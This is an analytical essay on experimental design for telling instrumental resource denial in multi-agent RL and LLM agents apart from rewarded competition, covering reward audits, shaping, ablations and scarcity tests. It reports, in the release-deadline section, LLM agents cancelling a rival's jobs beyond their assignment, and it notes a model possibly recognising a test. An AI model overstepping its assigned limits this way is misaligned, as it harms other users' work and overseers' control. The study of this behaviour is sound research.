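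Checking what agents are rewarded for requires the list of reward terms, not just a description. In a team battle from the same collection, the default settings reward an agent with 0.2 for attacking an opponent. Farama describes these agents as rewarded for their individual performance, which sounds like an independent reward.

### What each explanation predicts

Even when an experiment's reward passes the audit, agents can still deny each other resources for several reasons, so the experiment needs conditions in which those reasons lead to different behaviour. To see how to choose these conditions, suppose two agents can each gather at most 10 units. They can split the supply equally, or A can give up 1 unit to block B, leaving B with nothing.

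When the supply is 8, sharing gives each agent 4 units. If A blocks B, A gets all 8 but loses 1 for blocking, which leaves it with 7, a gain of 3 over sharing. When the supply is 20, each agent already gets the 10 units it can gather, so blocking only reduces A's total by 1. In a third condition, the supply is again 8, but the units withheld from B are destroyed. Blocking then leaves A with 3 units instead of 4.

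If A's reward is its own result minus B's, sharing always scores 0, and blocking scores 7, 9 and 3 in the three conditions. For an agent with an independent reward and a liking for blocking worth 2 units, each value is 2 higher than the independent agent's. The table also includes an agent that gives B's result a weight of 0.15.

| What A values | Supply 8 | Supply 20 | Supply 8, withheld units destroyed |
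|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Own result minus B's | +7 | +9 | +3 |
| Own result, plus 2 for blocking | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Own result minus 0.15 × B's | +3.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

*Change in what A values when it blocks instead of sharing*

At a supply of 8, every agent in the table should block. The other two conditions separate instrumental denial from the other explanations, because only the agent that cares solely about its own result should stop blocking in both.

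The last row shows that even a small direct reward for B's loss can spoil the comparison. If A's score subtracts w times B's result, blocking at a supply of 20 changes that score by −1 + 10w, because A loses 1 unit and B loses 10. Blocking therefore raises A's score whenever w is above 0.1. A reward that is nine parts A's own result and one part B's loss, a ratio of about 0.11, would favor blocking even when there is plenty for both. When the withheld units are destroyed, B loses only 4, so w must exceed 0.25. Plenty is thus the more sensitive test for a small competitive term, because B has more to lose.

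Relative reward and a liking for blocking both predict blocking in all three conditions, so experimenters need another way to tell them apart. One option is to raise the penalty for blocking until A stops. At a supply of 20, an agent with the liking should stop when the penalty passes 2, while an agent with the full relative reward should continue up to 10. An agent that puts a weight of only 0.2 on B's result should also stop at 2. When the withheld units are destroyed, however, that agent should stop at 0.8, while the agent with the liking should still stop at 2. Comparing the conditions separates these two agents because B's possible loss differs between them, and only a reward for B's loss changes with the size of that loss.

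The table omits error and role-play because neither explanation depends on these sums. A confused agent should block about as often as it takes any other pointless action that loses it 1 unit, so the experiment should include such an action for comparison. A language model acting out a scene should respond more to the story than to the quantities. If it blocks "a bitter rival" at a supply of 20 but shares with "the other team" under the same rules, the wording explains the difference.

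### Why one environment cannot settle the matter

At a supply of 8, as on the ten-apple patch, we can't tell what A values from its behaviour alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour, faces this problem in general. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much remains undetermined even with unlimited data. Knowing everything an optimal agent would do in one environment narrows the possible rewards only to those that make the same actions best in every state, and we still can't tell how much better those actions are than the alternatives. For example, +3 and +7 in the first column of the table both mean that A blocks.

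Agents that choose somewhat at random reveal more, since they take better actions more often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents of this kind. For a single choice between blocking and sharing, their model makes the probability of blocking

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/λ)),

where Δ is the entry in the table and λ sets how random the agent is. With λ = 1, the agent that values only its own result blocks 95% of the time at a supply of 8 and 27% of the time in the other two conditions. With the liking for blocking, the rates become 99%, 73% and 73%. (So some blocking at a loss is compatible with a purely instrumental agent. The experimenter should look at how the rate changes between conditions, not at whether it reaches zero.)

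Even exact rates don't settle the reward, though, if they come from one environment. Choose any function v that gives a number to every state. Cao and colleagues prove that there is then exactly one reward f that would produce the observed policy π and make v the true value of each state:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. With 50 states, we can choose 50 numbers freely, and every choice gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the policy reflects only the total. If an agent shuts a gate, an observer can't tell how much it values shutting the gate itself and how much it values the apples that follow.

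### Shaping, and rewards that agree only in training

Some differences between rewards are harmless. Designers often add small payments to help an agent learn faster, a technique known as shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that such a payment never changes which policy is optimal if, for a move from state s to state s′, it has the form

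γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The payment works like a loan. The agent receives the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving, so over a complete episode the payments add up to a constant that no action can alter. This holds whatever the environment's dynamics are, that is, whatever its rules about which actions lead where. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added payment has this guarantee.

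Other rewards give the same results in training but different ones afterwards. The blocking example shows the difference if we split it into two steps, so that A first blocks or shares and then eats, without discounting. The potential is the number of units that A has secured but not yet eaten. It is 0 at the start, 8 after blocking, 4 after sharing, and 0 again after the meal. For comparison, another reward gives 7 for the act of blocking, 4 for sharing and nothing for food.

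| Reward | Blocking, supply 8 | Sharing, supply 8 | Blocking, withheld units destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For food | −1, then 8 | 0, then 4 | −1, then 4 |
| For food, with shaping | 7, then 0 | 4, then 0 | 3, then 0 |
| For the act | 7, then 0 | 4, then 0 | 7, then 0 |

*A's payments in the first and second step*

At a supply of 8, the last two rewards always give A the same amount, so they can't be distinguished using any record from that environment, even one that includes every reward A received. If blocking destroys the withheld units, the shaped reward gives 3 for blocking and 4 for sharing, so A should share, as it should when the reward is for food alone. The reward for the act still gives 7 for blocking and 4 for sharing, so A should block.

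Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. For any reward function and any two sets of dynamics, there is a second reward function that gives every action the same average reward as the first under the training dynamics, but any average rewards you like wherever the new dynamics differ. Their proof needs reward functions that can depend on the state an action leads to. Cao and colleagues' result covers reward functions that depend only on the state and the action, and there too the training dynamics enter the fitted reward through T. So even if A behaves in training just as an agent that only wants food would, that doesn't guarantee what it will do when blocking stops producing food, which has to be tested by changing the environment.

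Shaping is also a reason to audit whole episodes. Suppose the potential Φ is minus the number of apples in B's store. A then gains a point whenever B loses an apple, and in an audit of single steps, this would look like a direct reward for denial. But A also loses a point whenever B gains an apple, and when the episode ends and the potential returns to zero, A receives a point for every apple B still has. Without discounting, the total equals B's initial store, whatever A does. If a time limit cuts the episode off and the code omits that final reward, the total is instead the number of apples by which B's store shrank, so A has an incentive to empty it.

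The guarantee carries over to several learners, with some limits. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. But a game may have several equilibria, perhaps one in which both agents leave the gate open and another in which each tries to shut it first, and shaping could still affect which one the agents learn.

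The guarantee also doesn't cover agents that haven't finished learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial value estimates already include the potential. With the potential in the last example, A would start out as if it valued states in which B has little. Enough training removes this bias, but an agent tested early might still show it. An experiment on denial is therefore safer without a shaping term that refers to the rival.

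### What a second environment adds

Observing agents with the same reward in two environments can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that they differ in a way that separates immediate reward from future value. Supplies of 8 and 9 would be nearly useless here, since every agent in the table should block in both. They also warn that if the two environments barely differ in this way, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The proof assumes that the observer knows how random the agent is. For agents without this randomness, earlier work that they cite recovers the reward only up to scale and an added constant, and requires suitably chosen environments.

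Changing the discount factor is often easier than rebuilding the environment. In the two-step version, A loses a point for blocking immediately and eats one step later, so with a reward for food the gain from blocking is 8γ − 1 − 4γ = 4γ − 1. Below γ = 0.25, blocking lowers A's return. The reward for the act arrives immediately, so it favours blocking by 3 points at any discount factor. If agents trained with a very low γ still block, something is rewarding them immediately for doing so.

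These theorems assume that the agent behaves optimally for its reward in each environment, which limits their use in experiments on trained agents. If the experimenter trains a fresh copy of A at each supply, the assumption is roughly true, but the inferred reward is the one the experimenter wrote, which the audit has already examined. This is still a useful check, since any reward the audit missed would show up in the behaviour. To infer the goal a particular policy has learned, the experimenter must freeze it and vary the supply, and a frozen policy may be far from optimal in an environment it wasn't trained on. An agent trained only at a supply of 8 may keep blocking at 20 simply because it was never trained with a plentiful supply. Training it on supplies from 4 to 24, with a few amounts left out for the test, makes this much less likely.

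## Changing the reward while keeping the environment fixed

An audit can show that agents are rewarded for a rival's loss, but not how much of their denial depends on that reward. In a reward ablation, an experimenter measures this by removing that reward, keeping everything else the same, and seeing how much denial remains. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, built twenty environments that make such changes easy. Their software calculates each agent's payoff from all the agents' actions, then converts the payoffs into rewards in a separate step. The experimenter can reward an agent for its own payoff, for the average payoff, or for its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs, without changing the rules of the environment.

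Those options run from selfish to cooperative. An experiment on denial needs the opposite direction, a reward that falls as the rival does better:

r_A = A's result − w × B's result.

With w = 0, the reward is independent. With w = 1 for both agents, the two rewards sum to zero, so neither agent can gain without the other losing. Only w = 0 removes the direct reward for the other agent's losses. A non-zero-sum control isn't enough, because with w = 0.5 the rewards no longer sum to zero but A still gains half a point for every point B loses.

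### Running the comparison

The experimenter trains several agents from scratch at each value of w, with the same map, actions, observations, supply and number of training steps, then measures each agent's counterfactual deprivation against the same take-only agent. If both agents' rewards change, B may start shutting gates too, and A's behaviour will then reflect a more hostile partner as well as its own new reward. The experimenter can avoid this by changing only A's reward and training A beside the same frozen B.

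It helps to work out in advance where the ablation should change A's behavior. On the ten-apple patch with γ = 0.9, shutting the gate at once raises A's return by about 1.42 + 3.10w. This gain is positive even at w = 0, so A should shut the gate at every weight. On the endless patch the gain is 9w − 1, so A should shut the gate only if w is above 1/9.

If A still denies B the resource at w = 0, rewarding A for B's loss wasn't necessary to produce the denial. The denial may be instrumental, but the ablation rules out only one of the other explanations. It also doesn't explain why the agents at w = 1 shut the gate on the ten-apple patch, because they have both an instrumental reason and a direct reward for doing so.

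If the denial disappears at w = 0, the direct reward was necessary for it in that environment. This counts against instrumental denial only if denial would have improved A's own result. On the endless patch it wouldn't have, so an agent that leaves the gate open there is behaving as the instrumental account predicts.

Agents with independent rewards can still compete for resources. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), three agents collect resources worth 30, 5 or 3 points. Rewarding the agents for their joint total ended the competition, although one agent then always collected the least valuable resource. A third reward penalised agents for requesting too many resources. Two agents still competed for the 30-point resource under it, and the results fell between those for the joint and independent rewards. Similarly, a rival at w = 0 could go hungry because another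 agent takes food for itself.

### Pong with one number changed

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) ran an early reward ablation using the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Each player received −1 for missing the ball and a reward ρ when the opponent missed it. They trained pairs of agents at nine values of ρ. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum, and at ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever either misses. Tampuu and colleagues describe the values between as a transition from competition to cooperation. At ρ = 0 the reward is independent, because each player loses points only for its own misses.

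| ρ | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

*Behaviour after training, for six of the nine values*

The player who wins a point serves next. At ρ = 0, an agent can only lose points by playing on, and the agents stopped serving deliberately. Their serves took about 400 frames, which is how long a serve takes if it happens only through random actions. But they still hit nearly as many shots off the walls as the zero-sum agents did. Such shots are presumably harder to return, and an agent with ρ = 0 has an instrumental reason to make the opponent miss even though it gets no reward for the miss itself. The point ends without the agent missing, and the agent can then delay the next point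 because it serves.

The data can't confirm that the agents acted for this reason. Wall bounces also became rarer as agents improved, and the agents at ρ = 0 had the shortest rallies, so they may have been worse players. Avoiding serves could have left them with less practice, although the agents at ρ = −1 were just as reluctant to serve and still learned to keep the ball going for hundreds of hits. The jump to 1.11 bounces at ρ = 0.25 is also hard to interpret. Each figure is an average over ten games, apparently all played by a single trained pair, so a quirk of one training run would look just like an effect of the reward.

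### Retraining an agent and telling it about a reward

Tampuu and colleagues trained new agents for each reward. With a language model, describing a different reward in the prompt takes much less compute than retraining. Retraining shows what behaviour a reward produces, given a particular environment and learning method, whereas prompting shows how an already trained model responds to a description of the reward. The model may ignore the description, combine it with preferences from earlier training, or treat it as a cue to role-play.

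A model may not respond to stated payoffs at all. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tested models in scenarios where the payoffs favoured a "tragedy of the commons" over a cooperative "green transition". It varied whether the models had personas and whether they could see the payoffs. Over 99% of the outcomes for two Qwen models were green transitions when the models had personas, couldn't see the payoffs, or both. When they had no personas and could see the payoffs, 39.6% of the smaller model's outcomes and 88.6% of the larger one's were tragedies. No other model came close to following the payoffs in these scenarios. If an experimenter had changed the payoffs while the personas were in place, the Qwen models would probably have behaved the same under both rewards, regardless of how they would respond to the payoffs without personas.

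Models can also add a weight on the other agent's result that nobody put in the prompt. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight language models to choose how many points they and a peer would receive. One menu offered these options:

| Option | Own points | Peer's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

If a model values its own points minus w times the peer's, it should choose A when w is below 1/6, B up to 2/3, C up to 3/4 and D above that. The model's choice therefore indicates w without an instrumental motive, because the peer's loss doesn't earn the model points. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that some models sacrificed their own points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others maximised their own. The prompts also told the model whether it was ahead or behind, which invites comparison, so the measured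 w partly reflects the prompt.

A model can also put an unstated positive weight on its rival's payoff. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models that could cooperate considered other agents' payoffs in their written reasoning and didn't just maximise their own. The paper models this with a function that adds the others' estimated payoffs to the agent's own. When the agents were alike, they tended to maximise the total. A model told that only its own result counts may therefore spare its rival even when denying it resources would improve that result, which would make instrumental denial look weaker than the stated reward predicts.

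Changing a description often changes several things at once. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models debate questions, with or without a prompt that made the debate zero-sum. A judge model scored the answers for exaggeration, aggression, inflammatory language and flattery. With the prompt, the combined score rose from 0.25 to 1.15 on research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. But the prompt also included a warning that the loser would be removed from the platform, so the models may have responded to the relative reward, the threat, or the drama of the scene. Adding a judge that gave objective comments during the debate lowered the essay score from 1.18 to 0.71, although the prize and the threat stayed the same. None of the scored behaviors is resource denial, but an experiment on denial that used such a prompt would have the same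 ambiguity.

### Two agents and a release deadline

Kanchi's main experiment, in a single-author preprint, changes the described reward more cleanly. Two agents, both copies of the same language model, each prepare a software release by getting a series of automated jobs to pass. Both need machines from a shared pool, which serves jobs in the order they joined the queue. The deadline is round 12, and one agent starts behind. Each agent is responsible only for its own release, but the system also lets it cancel or restart the other's jobs. Kanchi calls this a crossing because the agent crosses the boundary of its assignment. A crossing can lower the other agent's score from 100 to 0, and it is the only way to set that agent back.

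If S_i is an agent's own score and S_j is its rival's, the reward is

R_i(λ) = (1 − λ)S_i + λ(50 + (S_i − S_j)/2).

Collecting the terms gives

R_i(λ) = (1 − λ/2)S_i − (λ/2)S_j + 50λ.

At λ = 0, the agent's reward is its own score. At λ = 1, its own score and its rival's have equal and opposite weights, and the two agents' rewards always sum to 100. Even at λ = 0.2, the rival's score has one ninth the weight of the agent's own, and shutting the gate starts to increase the agent's reward on the endless patch.

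The experiment independently varied three features of the prompt: whether it described an independent or a relative reward, whether it listed the action against the rival among the available moves, and whether it stated what the action would do. The tool worked even when the prompt didn't list the action. Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each of the eight conditions in this 2×2×2 design with three models, using the same starting states throughout.

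| Reward described | Action against the rival | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Unlisted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative | Unlisted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | Listed, payoff unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

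*Episodes with a crossing, out of 52. Each "unlisted" row stands for two conditions, with the payoff stated and unstated, and the counts are the same in both.*

When the action was listed without its payoff, changing the reward clearly affected Sonnet 4.5. The increases for GLM-5 and DeepSeek could be due to chance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054 and 0.24). When the payoff was stated, the relative reward added 18, 49 and 42 episodes. Kanchi's nine main significance tests don't include this comparison, but differences of that size in 52 episodes are very unlikely to be due to chance.

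Listing the action mattered as much as the reward. When the prompt left it out, no model crossed under either reward, so an ablation with only those conditions would have shown no effect of the relative reward. (GLM-5 returned no text on 28–35% of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, so some of its zeros reflect missing answers.) An earlier test with the queue of security incidents followed the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5 crossed in none of ten episodes without the listing, six when the prompt listed the action, and nine when it also stated the effect. DeepSeek crossed in none until the prompt also stated the effect, and then in ten. Kanchi writes that no model crossed in this test without the listing, but the table of results shows one such episode for GLM-5.

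A menu may also suggest the action to a model that wouldn't otherwise have considered it. This design holds the menu fixed while changing the reward, which keeps that effect from being mistaken for an effect of the reward.

### What the rival's loss was worth

Kanchi describes crossing as "the instrumentally rational move" for an agent that pursues only its assigned objective. But in the relative-reward conditions, the rival's score is part of that objective. Suppose an agent won't finish its release and its rival will. At λ = 1, the agent's reward is 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. Ruining the rival's release raises that reward to 50, although the agent's own score stays at zero. At λ = 0, its reward is zero either way. The relative reward therefore fails the audit by 50 points, while the independent reward passes.

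Most of Kanchi's effect is directly rewarded competition, because instrumental denial has to serve a goal that doesn't mention the rival. Of the 156 episodes with a crossing, 147 had the relative reward, although both rewards had equal numbers of episodes. Cancelling the rival's jobs is a means to a higher reward, but so is any rewarded behaviour, including shutting gates when an agent is rewarded for each gate it shuts. The distinction matters less for Kanchi's purpose, which was to find out when agents overstep their assignments. The advice that follows from the experiment, not to frame objectives in relative terms, fits the competitive reading well.

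The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In 347 of 396 crossings across the release experiments, counting separate acts rather than episodes, the model cited the reward formula or its relative standing. In 196 of them it wrote out the competitive arithmetic, for example that it would get 50 + (100 − 0)/2 = 100 if it finished and its rival didn't. Models cited the formula or their standing in 341 of 383 crossings under the relative reward and 6 of 13 under the independent one. The figure for the independent reward is hard to interpret, because a model could cite that formula without its standing influencing what it did. Written reasons are weaker evidence than the difference in behaviour between the rewards, since a model may act for reasons that it doesn't write down.

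The experiment has no condition, including those with independent rewards, in which denial demonstrably helped an agent's own result. Clearing the rival's jobs could free machines in the shared pool, but the agent that started behind never finished its release in any of 1,247 episodes, whether or not there was a crossing. Simulations with optimal play show that it could have finished by round 10 without touching the rival. When the reward was independent and the payoff unstated, the models never interfered, but they had no demonstrated reason to, so this result isn't evidence against instrumental denial.

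That leaves the nine episodes with a crossing under the independent reward, three from Sonnet 4.5 and six from DeepSeek, all with the payoff stated. DeepSeek's six against none is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test, uncorrected for multiple tests), but Sonnet's three against none could easily be (p = 0.24). Some of these agents may have believed that clearing the queue would help them finish, which would be an instrumental motive even if they were wrong. Others may have put their own weight on the rival's score, as some models did in the point-allocation game, or taken the stated payoff as a recommendation. With so few cases, reading the reasoning behind each of the 13 acts would be more informative than further statistics.

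The incident queue comes closer to testing instrumental denial. In the early version, 43 of 44 crossings came from an agent that the rival was keeping out of a slot it needed at that moment. Kanchi calls this instrumental self-help, and the timing is consistent with that. But an agent stuck in a queue is also losing, which under a relative reward gives it a second reason to hurt the agent ahead. The missing condition would combine an independent reward with a slot that the agent can get in time only by displacing its rival. A scripted agent could first confirm that displacing the rival raises the agent's own score. If language models then crossed much more often than in a matched condition where displacement gained them nothing, the relative reward couldn't be the explanation.

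### Controls that aren't independent, and models that refuse

Researchers should check that a reward is independent when it is described in a prompt, just as they would when it is written in code. Kanchi's early experiments included a condition labelled independent in which the prompt told the agents that their reward depended on both agents' scores. Crossings in that condition would have looked like denial without a competitive reward. The later experiment corrected the wording, and Kanchi warns that earlier comparisons with the independent condition have this flaw. Researchers can test for this problem by giving the model several pairs of final scores and asking what its reward would be. If its answer changes with the rival's score, the model is not treating its reward as independent.

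The two newest Claude models in the study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never crossed in 100 combined episodes. Twenty of those episodes used the incident queue with the action unlisted, a condition in which the other models almost never crossed either. The difference was clearer when the action was listed and its effect stated. Each newer model then crossed in none of ten episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine. Zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. In their reasoning, the newer models named the action and rejected it, mostly because it would be harmful or unfair (about 88%) and less often because the resource belonged to someone else (about 28%). Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested.

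A reward ablation with Sonnet 5.5 alone would probably have found no difference between the rewards, even though the relative reward increases with the rival's losses. The model identified this gain but declined to pursue it. The reward defines success for a prompted model, but how far the model will go to achieve it depends on its training.

### Taking hunger out of the reward

A reward ablation can also test why agents hold stock. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents to harvest, trade and eat fruit. Apple farmers harvest apples reliably but get more reward from eating bananas, which they have only a 5% chance of harvesting per step. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and preferences. An agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses a point per step until it eats. This hunger penalty makes a small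 reserve of fruit useful, even though it doesn't directly depend on stock or other agents.

When Johanson and colleagues set the penalty to zero, the agents carried less than one fruit of each kind on average, and trade almost vanished. With the penalty, each type of farmer carried a surplus of the fruit that it harvested well. The penalty therefore caused the agents to hold stock, even though they were never directly rewarded for holding it. This shows that a reserve can appear and disappear with the need for it, as the instrumental account of holding stock predicts. It isn't hoarding in the strict sense, because the agents could use what they carried.

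The result is hard to interpret because fruit is also useful for trade. Johanson and colleagues had two explanations for why trade failed without hunger. Agents might eat everything at once and have nothing to offer, or they might spend their time on the fruit they liked best and never have the kind that others wanted. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a third condition with no hunger penalty, in which each farmer could harvest only its own kind of fruit. If eating everything at once were the whole problem, trade should still have failed. Trade did emerge, but later than with the penalty and after a period in which the agents carried almost nothing, so both explanations seem partly right.

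In the third condition, the agents began to carry a surplus at about the time they began to trade, after roughly 30 million steps. So agents will carry a surplus without any threat of hunger once they have found another use for it. In the first two conditions, removing the penalty also kept the agents from discovering trade, so comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that the threat of hunger explains the whole surplus.

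The hunger penalty made the agents that had it carry fruit early in training, which led them to discover trade. These agents soon learned to avoid the penalty almost completely, so a log of rewards from late in training would contain hardly any hunger penalties, and an experimenter reading it might wrongly conclude that the penalty was irrelevant.

### When a new reward changes more than the motive

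The same thing can happen with denial. Suppose agents shut the gate at w = 1 and leave it open at w = 0. The reward for B's loss may have been their motive, or it may have helped them discover a strategy that would also have increased their reward at w = 0. On the ten-apple patch, shutting the gate gains A about three times as much reward at w = 1 as at w = 0. The larger gain is easier to detect amid the noise of training, so agents at w = 0 may learn to shut the gate much later or not at all.

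A scripted policy can show whether training at w = 0 missed a better strategy. The experimenter makes A shut the gate at once and computes the return with the independent reward. If this return is higher than the trained policy's, the absence of denial is weak evidence about what the reward favours. Starting some training episodes with the gate already shut would let the agents experience the result without being rewarded for shutting it. Comparing learning curves, rather than behaviour after a fixed number of steps, helps to identify agents that merely learn more slowly.

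The result of removing a reward term also depends on the learning algorithm. In the fruit market, agents trained with an older algorithm called A2C never learned to trade, even with the hunger penalty, and half of them did no better than an agent that stood still and starved. Removing the penalty couldn't have reduced trade among these agents, so the ablation would have missed an effect that appeared with a better algorithm.

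Changing w can also change the scale of the reward. In Kanchi's formula, finishing a release is worth 100 points at λ = 0 and 50 at λ = 1, because the weight on the agent's own score halves. A fairer control would keep that weight and replace the rival's score with a constant, such as 50. The reward would then be 25 + S_i/2, which favours the same actions as S_i alone. For agents in training, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged but can alter how fast they learn. Language models in a prompted game don't learn from rewards in this way, but the size of the rewards may still affect their choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies every penalty in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, so that penalties of 10 and 6 become 1 and 0.6. Rational players should ignore the change, but it affected how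 the models cooperated.

Pant and Yu found that certain algorithms produced invalid numbers in some environments under one type of reward but not under another. They mark these failed runs and exclude them from averages, which is better than counting each one as an agent that chose not to compete. In one two-agent environment, adding runs to an initial set of seven lowered the average returns of four algorithms by 59% to 93%. For two of these algorithms, a statistical test suggested that the runs fell into separate groups, with returns around 3,000 in one and above 40,000 in the other. Pant and Yu pooled runs with different rewards for this test, which could itself produce separate groups. Even so, an experimenter who trains a handful of agents per reward and compares the averages could easily mistake luck for an effect of w. Plotting the deprivation caused by each trained agent separately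 would show whether all the agents at w = 0 cause a little deprivation or a few of them have found the gate and use it every time.

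## Changing how scarce the resource is

An experimenter can also keep the reward the same and change the amount of the resource. As the blocking example showed, instrumental denial should fall towards zero once there is more of the resource than the two agents can gather, while denial that depends on a relative reward should continue.

### How denial should change with supply

In the blocking example, where each agent can gather at most 10 units and blocking costs A one unit, A's gain from blocking depends on the supply like this:

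| Supply | Gain if A values its own result | Gain if A values its own result minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +3 |
| 8 | +3 | +7 |
| 10 | +4 | +9 |
| 14 | +2 | +9 |
| 18 | 0 | +9 |
| 20 or more | −1 | +9 |

With the independent reward, the gain rises and then falls. At a supply of 1, B's share is only half a unit, which is less than A gives up to block B. Instrumental denial should therefore be strongest at moderate rather than extreme scarcity, and an experiment that compares only very scarce and abundant supplies might find little denial in either. With the relative reward, the gain rises to 9 and stays there. Five or six levels of supply are enough to distinguish the two patterns.

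The series needs an end point where the resource really is plentiful. An experimenter can check this by measuring what A eats alone and what it eats beside an agent that takes only what it uses. If the two amounts are equal, B's eating takes nothing from A. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), an experiment on language-model agents that share an energy supply, uses abundance as a negative control, a condition in which the effect should be absent. It also includes a control at the threshold between scarcity and abundance. In the blocking example, B's eating stops reducing what A eats at a supply of 20, but an agent with an independent reward should stop blocking as soon as the supply passes 18, because it loses a unit by blocking. Testing just below and just above 18 would show whether A responds to this point or only to general signs of abundance.

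Supply during training and supply at test should vary separately, because they answer different questions. Suppose one agent's denial depends on whether it is useful, and another agent simply repeats what training reinforced:

| Supply in training | Supply at test | Denial if it depends on usefulness | Denial if it is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Scarce | High | High |
| Scarce | Plentiful | Low | High |
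| Plentiful | Scarce | High, if the agent knows how | Low |
| Plentiful | Plentiful | Low | Low |

When the supply is the same in training and at test, the two agents behave alike. The third row is the hardest to interpret, because an agent trained with plenty may never have learned to shut a gate or aim a beam. If it leaves its rival alone when food runs short, that may be because it lacks the skill. The second row avoids this problem, but an agent trained only on scarcity may not recognise plenty. Training on a range of supplies, as suggested earlier, helps with both problems.

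### Gathering

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of experiment with Gathering, the two-player apple game. Each apple is worth one point and grows back a fixed number of frames after an agent eats it. An agent hit twice by the other's beam leaves the game for a fixed time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, and firing has no penalty beyond the step it takes.

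Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and, separately, how long an agent was removed after being hit. They trained agents in each environment for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, and measured how often the agents fired while both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal was long, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

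Agents with a higher discount factor also fired more readily, which makes sense if they fire so that they can collect more apples afterwards. But where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even these agents didn't learn to attack, as the instrumental account predicts.

Agents with larger neural networks also fired more often. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, which requires almost no attention to the rival. An agent with a small network may therefore fire rarely only because it has not learned to aim well. Giving agents a larger store of past experience to learn from reduced aggression, apparently because practice improves dodging more than aiming.

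In Gathering, an agent's reward doesn't depend on hits, the rival's apples or relative standing, so the game passes the reward audit. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn denial without being directly rewarded for it. It doesn't show that they use denial as a means to an end, because removing the rival still raised an agent's return during training. An agent trained where apples were scarce may have learned to shoot at any rival it sees, whatever the supply. Agents trained where apples were plentiful fired less because their training gave them no reason to fire.

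Leibo and colleagues could have tested this, because they moved trained agents between environments. To estimate the payoffs of peaceful and aggressive policies against each other, they matched agents trained with plentiful apples against agents trained with scarce ones, at every level of supply. But they don't report whether the aggressive agents refrained from firing when apples were plentiful.

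Under those payoffs, when the game was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Part of the reason is fear. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Fear could also sustain denial when apples are plentiful. An agent removed for 25 steps loses 25 steps of eating however many apples there are, so even with an independent reward it has a good reason to shoot an aggressive rival first. A fair test with plentiful apples therefore needs a rival that can't shoot.

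### Firing while waiting

Scarcity raises the value of a hit, but it also reduces what an agent gives up by firing. If apples are plentiful and an agent can collect one every two steps, it loses an apple by firing twice. If the next apple won't appear for another 50 steps, it loses nothing by firing twice, so training doesn't discourage the habit. Agents might therefore fire more when apples are scarce even if hits were useless.

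Idle firing probably doesn't explain all of the results in Gathering. There is no obvious reason why it should become more common when a hit rival stays away for longer or when the agent has a higher discount factor, and learning it shouldn't require a larger network. But it could still account for some of the rise in firing as the resource gets scarcer, and we can't tell how much from the published rates.

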